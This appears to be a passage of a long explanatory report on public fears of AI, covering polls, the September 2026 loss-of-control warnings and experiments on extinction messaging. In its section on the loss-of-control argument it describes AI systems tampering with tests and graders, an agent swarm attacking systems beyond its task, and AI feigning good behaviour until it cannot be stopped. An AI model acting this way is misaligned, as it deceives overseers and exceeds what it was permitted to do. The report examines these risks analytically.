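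The companies' strictest safeguards also address a different danger from the one in the court files. The New Republic notes that companies' published safety frameworks tend to focus on catastrophic risks. The known attackers asked about ordinary weapons, wrote manifestos or looked for encouragement, none of which a safeguard against biological weapons would have stopped.

### Probability neglect

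Sunstein's idea of probability neglect is that a terrible outcome can distract people from how unlikely it is. The idea draws on an experiment that the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of something bad, which was losing $20 for some and a short, painful but harmless electric shock for others.

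| Median payment to avoid the outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose from 1% to 99%, people offered 18 times as much to avoid losing money, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. At 99% they would pay more to avoid losing the money, while at 1% they would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the loss. The thought of a shock seems to have frightened people almost as much when it was very unlikely as when it was nearly certain.

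Sunstein later tested whether a vivid description could have this effect. He asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the median answer was $25 for a risk of one in a million and $100 for one in 100,000. When he described it as gruesome and intensely painful, the median was $100 for both. The sample was small and nobody had to pay, but the experiment closely parallels Schmidt's warning. Both add a horrifying image to an outcome that people already know is bad, but no information about its probability.

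These experiments don't prove that fear of AI-assisted terrorism is excessive, because a small chance of an enormous harm can deserve more attention than a large chance of a minor one. For example, a yearly risk of one in 1,000 of an attack that kills 100,000 people amounts to an average of 100 deaths a year, far more than the known attacks involving chatbots have caused. Probability neglect is a reason to estimate how likely such an attack is, and the estimate may be alarming.

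### Can a short record be reassuring?

The known attacks are weak evidence that the warnings are exaggerated. No terrorist is known to have used a chatbot to cause an epidemic in the roughly four years that chatbots have been widely available, but this would probably be true even if the risk were high. At the biosecurity experts' baseline of 0.3% a year, the chance of four years without a large human-caused epidemic is about 99% (0.997⁴). At 1.5% a year, their estimate for a world with more capable AI, it is still about 94% (0.985⁴).

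The record is also partly out of date, because most of the attackers used models weaker than today's. A group that wants a more ambitious weapon may need years to prepare, so it may not appear in the record yet. A record of smaller attacks can give false comfort. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, the deadliest terrorist attack on American soil was the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168.

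However, the record is moderate evidence against a large effect of chatbots on conventional attacks so far. If chatbots turned ordinary extremists into skilled bomb-makers, investigators should by now have found several attackers who clearly owed their success to AI. They have found many who used AI, but the explosion in Las Vegas did little damage, and the link between the chatbot and the bomb is uncertain in Palm Springs and Delhi. The record provides almost no evidence about biological attacks.

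### Terrorism and AI among public fears

Chapman University in California asks Americans every year how much they fear each item on a long list. In April 2026 it surveyed 1,221 adults online, and two fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time. The Japanese blog Karapaia (2026) lists the results, five of which appear here.

| Fear | Rank | Afraid or very afraid |
|---|---|---|
| AI harming the political process | 3 | 51.9% |
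| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 4 | 51.8% |
| AI harming the economy | 7 | 49.7% |
| Biological warfare | 9 | 48.2% |
| A terrorist attack | 10 | 47.3% |

Tangermann (2026) used the comparison with a loved one's illness as the headline of *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, but changed the illness to cancer. The gap is a tenth of a percentage point, about one person in the sample, and fewer people feared AI harming the economy than feared a loved one's illness. The two AI fears are about damage to political and economic systems, as Marketplace points out in *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), and neither is about AI killing people.

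Fear of a terrorist attack has fallen since 2024, when Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) put it at 52.7%. The decline is not necessarily specific to terrorism, because fear of a loved one's illness fell even further, from 58.4%. Reports of attackers using chatbots have not visibly increased fear of terrorism.

Ipsos (2026) surveyed people in 30 countries and found that 77% saw disinformation as a real threat and 76% worried about hacking, with terrorism lower on the list. It also found that 66% believed an AI-based defence system could become a threat to humanity, a concern that had risen sharply. Ipsos asked only whether this *could* happen, so someone who thought the chance was tiny could still agree. A military system escaping control is also a different danger from a terrorist using a chatbot.

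The headline results of both surveys report AI and terrorism as separate fears, so they don't measure how many people fear the combination Schmidt described. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll, comes closer. It found that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

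## The September 2026 warnings about loss of control

Within five days in September 2026, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the dangers of its work, a colleague put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. All three were mainly concerned with loss of control. Polls over the next few weeks found widespread concern among Americans, but there is little evidence that the warnings caused it.

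### The argument in four steps

Specialists who expect people to lose control of AI usually reason in four steps, all of which critics dispute. Developers train AI systems by rewarding whatever scores well, the systems learn aims that nobody intended, they become able to act on those aims, and people fail to correct them.

The argument starts with how developers train AI systems. They can't write down everything they want from a system, so they score its answers or actions, using human ratings or automatic tests, and adjust it to get higher scores. Anything that raises the score becomes more common, including cheating. For example, a model trained to write programs that pass a set of tests might learn to tamper with the tests. Critics reply that developers can fix faulty scoring once they notice it, and have commercial reasons to, since customers don't want software that cheats. But if developers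 penalise only the cheating they catch, they may train the system to cheat in ways that are harder to see.

A system that cheats on a test does not necessarily have an aim. Scores measure what a system does, not why, so a system that tries to help people and one that only tries to score well could look the same throughout training. They would behave differently later, when cheating became easier or more rewarding. Many researchers, including those in Field's survey who saw AI as a controllable tool, doubt that AI systems have lasting aims. On this view, tampering with a test is a bad habit that the system has learned and may never show elsewhere.

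*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a recent incident that is relevant to both steps. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance, much as one would expect from the argument about scoring. The attacks on unrelated targets are harder to explain as a habit tied to one test. However, Amodei's comparison of the agents to a "fanatically devoted collective" suggests a motive that their behaviour alone can't establish.

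An unintended aim does little harm while an AI system is too weak to act on it, but Amodei thinks this protection is disappearing. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are increasingly able to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

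Sceptics can answer that the real swarm hurt nobody and did very little economic damage. Faster research may also run into limits that software can't quickly remove, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take. The sceptics' case was stronger in February, when Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet work alone long enough to escape human control. If Amodei is right about the pace since then, that judgement may already be out of date.

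Even a capable system with bad aims would do limited damage if people stopped it in time. Developers control the computers it runs on, and they can use other AI systems to help monitor it. Those who expect loss of control reply that a system that knew it could be stopped would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. Copies of the system running on hijacked computers would also be out of the developer's reach, and competition might discourage a company from shutting down a profitable system.

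Amodei (2026) partly agrees with the sceptics about this last step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, any single estimate of the probability of catastrophe includes a guess about how companies and governments will behave.

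Losing control would not necessarily kill everyone, so extinction requires a fifth step. If all five steps were equally likely, each would need about a 63% chance, given the earlier ones, for the chance of all five happening to reach 10% (0.63⁵). Someone who gave each step 30% would put the chance of extinction at about 0.2%. Moderate disagreement about each step can therefore produce a large disagreement about the outcome, though this calculation covers only one route to extinction.

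### What the three people said

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence.

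Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

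Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first measure. Amodei stressed that "pacing" did not mean halting model training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from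 them. He argued that an extra year or two now, however, could greatly reduce the risk.

According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's first commitment, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. When asked on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, President Trump said he had none and was worried about losing the AI race. He later called fears of extinction a hoax.

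### Which steps survived

Few people would have learned from the most quoted lines why AI might escape control. The table shows which parts of the argument appeared in Coxon's best-known words, Hubinger's reply and the two reasons Amodei gave for slowing down.

| Part of the argument | Coxon | Hubinger | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewards what scores well | – | – | Agents tried to hack their grader |
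| AI learns unintended aims | – | Alignment is unsolved | The swarm was misaligned |
| AI becomes able to act on them | "Self-improving superintelligence" | "Superintelligence" | AI helps to build better AI |
| People can't correct it | – | – | Progress could outrun human control |
| Outcome | "Gambling with our lives" | All humans die | Huge economic damage, then worse |
| Probability | – | Over 10% in ten years | – |

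The headlines left out even more. MPR News ran the Associated Press report as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), a cautious headline that gave neither a cause nor an outcome. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) had a longer headline, in which Coxon quit in alarm at what he saw in three years "at the lab". The three years included his time at OpenAI, and his main complaint was about a race between companies, but the wording suggests that he saw something alarming inside Anthropic. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) replaced "gambling", which at least suggests a chance of losing, with "playing".

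Hubinger's estimate also changed as it spread. He gave a chance of over 10% "within the next decade", or by about 2036. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), summarised this as over 10% "this decade", which most readers would take to mean by about 2030. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 requires more than twice as much risk per year as a 10% chance by 2036.

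The size of the audience is also uncertain. Fortune reported that 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts, and paddo later gave a figure of 169 million views, but one person can account for several views.

Some coverage included objections. According to SmarterArticles, the Guardian's analysis on 9 September quoted Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who thought "Terminator" scenarios were a large distraction from real issues. Her objection is to the priority people give the danger, and it doesn't address the four steps. A reader could follow the dispute without learning why specialists think training might produce a dangerous system, or why others doubt it.

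### The polls that followed

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei's essay appeared. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

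The largest of these groups chose "moderate", which has no fixed meaning. Someone who agreed with Hubinger and put the chance at 11% might choose it, and so might someone who put it at 40%. Without that group, the share falls to 37%. The 17% who chose "almost certain" put the chance much higher than Hubinger ever had in writing.

News outlets reported these judgements of risk as emotions. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described people who saw a risk as fearing it, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) went further by calling most Americans terrified. The poll figures in these articles do not measure how frightened anyone was.

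In a national poll of adults released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 73% in total. The wording is easy to agree with, because something can threaten survival without causing extinction and "could potentially" covers even remote possibilities. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) changed "concerned" to "fear".

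Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose people using AI, and 33% chose autonomous agents. A computer scientist at the university concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about misuse. The question can't show that, because it measures how many people are more worried about each threat, not how much more worried they are. Someone who is very worried about both but slightly more worried about misuse counts among the 52%.

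Even so, the result is striking because that month's warnings were mostly about AI acting on its own. Misuse may be easier to imagine, since people have seen others use technology to do harm. It also requires fewer of the disputed steps, because a criminal or a hostile government supplies the harmful goal.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, updated on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. From 18 to 21 September, The Economist and YouGov polled a sample that included 1,401 registered voters. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious".

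The party gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. Equal shares of the two groups thought destruction was almost certain. Republicans may see a risk to humanity and still not call AI's risks very serious, perhaps because they also see a danger in falling behind China.

Support for a pause depended on the alternatives offered. In the Politico poll, 48% thought AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continued development would probably accept a slowdown, which is closer to what Amodei proposed.

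### Did the warnings change opinion?

Only the same question, asked before and after the warnings, can show whether opinion changed. Two comparisons between polls give opposite results, and neither is sound because different pollsters asked different samples. The first also compares different questions. In June, Jain reported that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and in September Politico's poll found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of it, which would suggest a large rise in concern. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and in October *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64% from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which would suggest a fall.

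SmarterArticles makes this mistake in arguing that the September week "did move the numbers". It compares the 53% who thought AI likely to destroy humanity in an October 2025 poll with the 63% in Politico's poll, which offered different answer options.

In the best long-running poll question, YouGov asks how concerned people are about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) found 46% very or somewhat concerned in a large April 2023 poll, and YouGov (2023) found 43% among 1,989 adults that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% on a closely matching question from late 2024. National concern could evidently change by several points without any warning as prominent as Coxon's.

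Opinion has since divided along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026:

| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

The 19-point rise among liberals is far too large to be due to chance in samples of normal size. But it took place over three years, so most or all of it may have come before the September warnings, and the 2026 poll may predate them. If liberals made up 30% of adults and nobody else changed their minds, the rise would add only about six points to the national figure.

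Party politics could explain the split better than the content of the warnings. In 2023 conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals. By 2026 a Republican president was promoting rapid AI development, and people often take cues from politicians they support. Liberals may also have become more hostile to AI companies for other reasons, such as the companies' wealth or influence on the government. If the warnings alone had caused the change, conservatives should have become more concerned too, unless Trump's dismissals cancelled the effect.

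When Quinnipiac repeated its question in September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm, which the university described as "little changed" from March (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). This is some evidence that the public did not generally turn against AI over those six months. It is a poor test of the warnings' effect, because Coxon and Hubinger were writing about the end of humanity and the question was about daily life. A person could come to believe in a 10% chance of extinction and still find AI useful at work.

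Concern had also been growing for years. According to SmarterArticles, the Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by mid-2026. A poll taken soon after the warnings would therefore have found widespread concern even if nobody had heard them. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* introduces its findings with that week's "series of warnings", so readers could easily assume that the warnings caused the concern.

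SmarterArticles also argues that the warnings changed belief but not behaviour. It cites a London protest in February that drew about 300 people and a Gallup survey in March that did not include AI among its 16 categories of Americans' worries. Both came before the September warnings, so neither can show how people reacted to them. They do fit the earlier evidence that few people treat AI as a political priority. Experiments that show a warning to one randomly chosen group and not to another better measure its effects.

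### Warnings from the people who build AI

Amodei's company, Anthropic, stood to gain if people took his warning seriously. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race, preparing to go public and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Limits on the pace of development could protect a leader from its rivals. A warning that AI could take over the internet also advertises AI's power, and the same essay predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

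In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans shared this suspicion, saying that AI leaders' warnings were marketing meant to make their products look more powerful or important. About half thought the leaders believed what they said. Landymore concluded that the public was largely "buying" the warnings. That overstates the result, since about a quarter of people chose neither answer, and those who thought the leaders were sincere could still think they were wrong.

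Quinnipiac, however, found that only 24% of respondents had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. The two results are compatible. If the same people had answered both polls, at least about a quarter of them would have considered the leaders sincere and still distrusted them (50% + 74% − 100%). Someone who believes that Amodei fears his own technology has good reason to wonder why he keeps building it. Karpf similarly argues that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop giving him so much power.

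The more likely an interested party is to warn of danger when there is none, the less its warning should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader puts the chance of serious danger at 10%. If executives would issue a warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't, hearing one should raise the reader's estimate only to about 14%. If they would issue one only 10% of the time when the danger wasn't real, the estimate should rise to 50%. People who think the warnings are marketing are, in effect, assuming a high rate of false warnings.

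Self-interest explains some of the three warnings better than others. Coxon gave up his job and said he was leaving the industry, so his warning is hard to explain as marketing. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, but his admission that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence reflected poorly on it. Amodei's warning is the easiest to explain as marketing, though a company about to sell shares also takes a risk when its chief executive calls for limits on its main product. The Straits Times notes that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. That makes the company's promises less reliable without casting doubt on the danger itself.

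Selection also affects which views the public hears. AI companies employ thousands of people, and the public hears from the one who resigns in alarm, not from those who stay because they think the risk is small. People who take jobs in AI safety also tend to be worried already, as Field's survey suggests. However, paddo reports that Coxon's colleagues called his account "broadly accurate" and that Amodei agreed with him much more than he disagreed. Coxon's views were therefore not unusual within Anthropic.

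The warnings were also not independent. Hubinger was replying to Coxon, Amodei was responding to the same debate, and all three had worked at the same company, where they presumably saw similar evidence and heard similar arguments. Their three warnings in five days therefore deserve less weight than three from people who had reached the same conclusion without talking to each other.

Employees can see how models behave in training and how fast they are improving, often before anyone outside. This gives them no advantage in predicting whether governments would intervene or whether a hostile AI system could kill everyone, and Hubinger's 10% estimate depends on both.

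Outsiders can check some of the evidence, since Amodei links to an investigation by METR for his description of the OpenAI agents. He also wants evaluators such as METR to work inside AI companies and report incidents, which would make the early steps of the argument easier to test. Most Americans seem to want outside checks too. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

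## Experiments with extinction headlines and campaign messages

Randomised experiments are a better way to measure the effect of warnings like those of September 2026 than comparing polls from different months. In such experiments, warnings of catastrophe have made people rate AI as slightly more dangerous, without reliably lowering their ratings of the harm it does today. But when campaigners asked people which messages would get them to act, extinction ranked last of six themes.

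### The distraction objection

Critics who focus on present harms from AI, such as biased decisions and misinformation, often argue that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. *Nature* took this view in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks "are not constructive". Some critics add that the distraction benefits technology companies, presumably because a debate about future machines puts less pressure on the products they sell today.

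Warnings about extinction could distract from AI bias in several ways: readers might care less about it, newspapers might give it less space, and parliaments might spend less time on it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

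Three of the four groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

Participants then rated AI's possible effects on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a particular harm, "likelihood" was the chance that the harm would happen within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it did. The table shows how many points the catastrophe headlines moved the average rating.

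| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

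Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if all were false, the usual 5% threshold would have produced three or four positive results by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. Three results in the table remained statistically significant: both figures in the top row and the 0.18 below them.

The headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average would rise by the same 0.25 on the five-point scale if one reader in four moved up a single point and the rest didn't change their answers. The capability question is also the vaguest of the three, since AI may be capable of causing a harm that is very unlikely to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed after the first experiment that the question might mix likelihood with impact, so they added the other two.

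If extinction headlines distracted readers, ratings of present harms should have fallen. They fell only in the second experiment, by 0.42 points for impact, and that fall narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third experiment, which had more participants, they rose slightly. Judging from the p-value, the 95% range for that result runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which is consistent with a slight distraction but not with one as large as in the second experiment. The two experiments also differed in other ways. Half of the second sample was British, and participants rated one statement about present harms in the second experiment but several in the third.

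The 0.18-point rise in the first experiment is evidence for the opposite. Reading about one danger from AI may make the technology seem more dangerous in general.

Whichever headlines they read, participants in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though present harms include biased software and existential harms include human extinction. The rating scale may partly explain this, since someone who gives mass job losses a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher. It may also be another case of people's feelings responding poorly to the number of victims.

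The university's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, quotes Gilardi saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks, but none of the three questions was about worry. Participants mainly thought present harms were more likely, which is reasonable because many are already happening.

### Attention in the press and in parliaments

Hoes and Gilardi's participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, so the results can't show whether the effect lasts or what years of such headlines would do. The attendees in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also gave their new estimates straight after the Harvard talk.

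These experiments also can't show what happens when attention is scarce. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings on AI each year. If it gives four to extinction, only six remain for everything else, even if every member cares as much about bias as before. But alarm about extinction might lead the committee to hold twenty hearings, and bias might get more time than before. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to count articles, hearings and laws over several years, and separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of AI's growing importance.

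Some readers have nevertheless treated the question as settled. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from the study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". People on both sides of the argument could find support in the study, because Hoes's own announcement, which the post complains about, stressed that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom".

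### The campaigners' message test

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to build public pressure for AI regulation, tested messages to find out which ones would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. It published the results in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

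On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans judged 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message an average of 3.3 times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, because on an ordinary rating scale they might call everything important.

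Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly and appealed mostly to the oldest participants and Trump voters. Participants were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest score.

In the detailed results, extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's summary therefore overstates the finding when it describes extinction as the weakest theme "across all demographics".

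The ranking also doesn't show how well any message works. If messages about jobs led 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and messages about extinction led 10, the ranking would be the same as if the extinction messages had led nobody to sign. The foundation had no control group and did not observe whether anyone signed anything.

Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner might write about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the whole theme's result. Without it, participants would have picked mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. A badly written sentence could have lowered the extinction theme's result in the same way.

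The paper's writers are campaigners and policy specialists who say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail, but they had already argued that such messages don't mobilise people, and they present the test as confirming this.

Even the winning theme may not produce much political action. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Less than a year after the test, a warning about extinction reached a huge audience. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's resignation had spread when so many earlier warnings had not. A test of single sentences doesn't measure the effect of who is speaking or what they gave up to speak.

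### Do reminders of death explain the result?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages. People underestimate exponential growth, so rapid progress in AI feels unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The third explanation comes from terror management theory, which holds that awareness of death causes deep anxiety and that people protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's values. On this account, a message that everyone may die catches people's attention but then makes them defensive, so they dismiss it. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct evidence of this for AI.

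The foundation's results fit that explanation poorly. Weapons of mass destruction are also a reminder of death, yet they came third. The theme of children came second, although it made people in the focus groups think of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. The result for weapons would remain unexplained even if the theory concerns only a person's own death.

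A central finding of the theory also failed to replicate in a large study. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had thought about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment in 21 American laboratories with 2,220 participants. About half of the laboratories designed their own procedure from the published article, and the rest followed one based partly on advice from some of the original researchers. Neither group found the effect.

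The failure doesn't prove that the effect never existed. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and one of the original researchers had said that they would not run the study at that time. In a blog post about the project, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) allow that the effect might appear only in certain political climates. But Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports that when other researchers reanalysed the data in many different ways, most analyses gave evidence against the effect. In *Not so terrifying after all?*, Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) also failed to find it in their own experiments.

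Reminders of death do slightly change what people are thinking about. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had more than 3,400 students in 11 countries write about either their own death or dental pain. Many of the students then filled in incomplete words such as "COFF _ _", which could become "coffin" or "coffee". Students who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words, out of a possible six. Rife and colleagues suggest that this effect may be too weak to make people defend their values, which would explain why other studies found no such defence.

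These experiments measured loyalty to a country or thoughts of death, and none tested whether people dismiss a warning about AI. Given their results, the theory only weakly supports the claim that extinction messages must fail, though the experiments don't show that people read about extinction calmly. A simpler explanation is that Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought existential harm less likely than present harm, and people have less reason to sign a petition against something they don't expect to happen.

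### Fear appeals and something to do

A fear appeal is a message that describes a serious threat and recommends a way to avoid it. Health campaigns have used fear appeals for decades, for example to promote vaccination. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* outlines the extended parallel process model, a leading account of how fear appeals work.

According to this model, people who feel threatened try to control the danger, perhaps by getting vaccinated, if they think the recommended action would work and that they could carry it out. If they feel helpless, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the message, playing it down or rejecting it. The model therefore predicts, without any special theory about death, that many people will dismiss a warning of extinction that gives them nothing to do.

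Research on health gives this some support. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a review of sixty years of studies, which concluded that messages changed behaviour more when they strengthened people's belief that they could act effectively than when they mainly aroused fear. But *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long-running dispute between researchers who think fear makes people defensive and those who think it improves attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

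Evidence about behaviour is especially limited. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study adding a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

AI is also a harder case than vaccination. Someone who fears tetanus can get an injection, but the actions available against an AI takeover are collective, such as voting or protesting, and one person's contribution rarely decides the result. *Climate Catastrophe*, a study of fear appeals about climate change, notes that few researchers have applied the model to such collective action.

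*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an experiment that Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, testing fearful and hopeful messages about AI catastrophe. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. One covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

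The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also most increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for having a federal agency regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles were small enough to be chance. Its readers were also more likely to think that regulation would work, and they found the article more credible.

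This fits the extended parallel process model fairly well and counts against the idea that people simply shut out warnings of extinction. But Johanna urges caution, because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone might account for the results. And it didn't randomly assign belief in regulation, so people who already supported regulation may have been readier to think it would work.

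Political campaigners have also paired a threat with a remedy. An example video script from Blue Rose Research warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises guaranteed work, health care and housing. In experiments with more than 1,000 political videos, those with this kind of populist AI message increased support for the Democrats more than videos on other topics. That suggests the combination can win votes. It doesn't show how much the remedy contributed, because the published results compare topics, not the same threat with and without a remedy.

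### Believing in a danger and acting on it

The Zurich experiments and the campaigners' test measured different effects of extinction messages, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether the messages work. Of the four things a message can change, Hoes and Gilardi's main results concern judged probability, or something close to it, while the Seismic Foundation asked about willingness to act. An extinction message can move a reader up a point on the capability scale even if that reader finds a message about jobs a better reason to sign a petition.

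The studies also made different comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction headlines with no headlines, while the foundation compared extinction messages with other messages. An extinction message could therefore be more effective than no message and still be the least effective of six.

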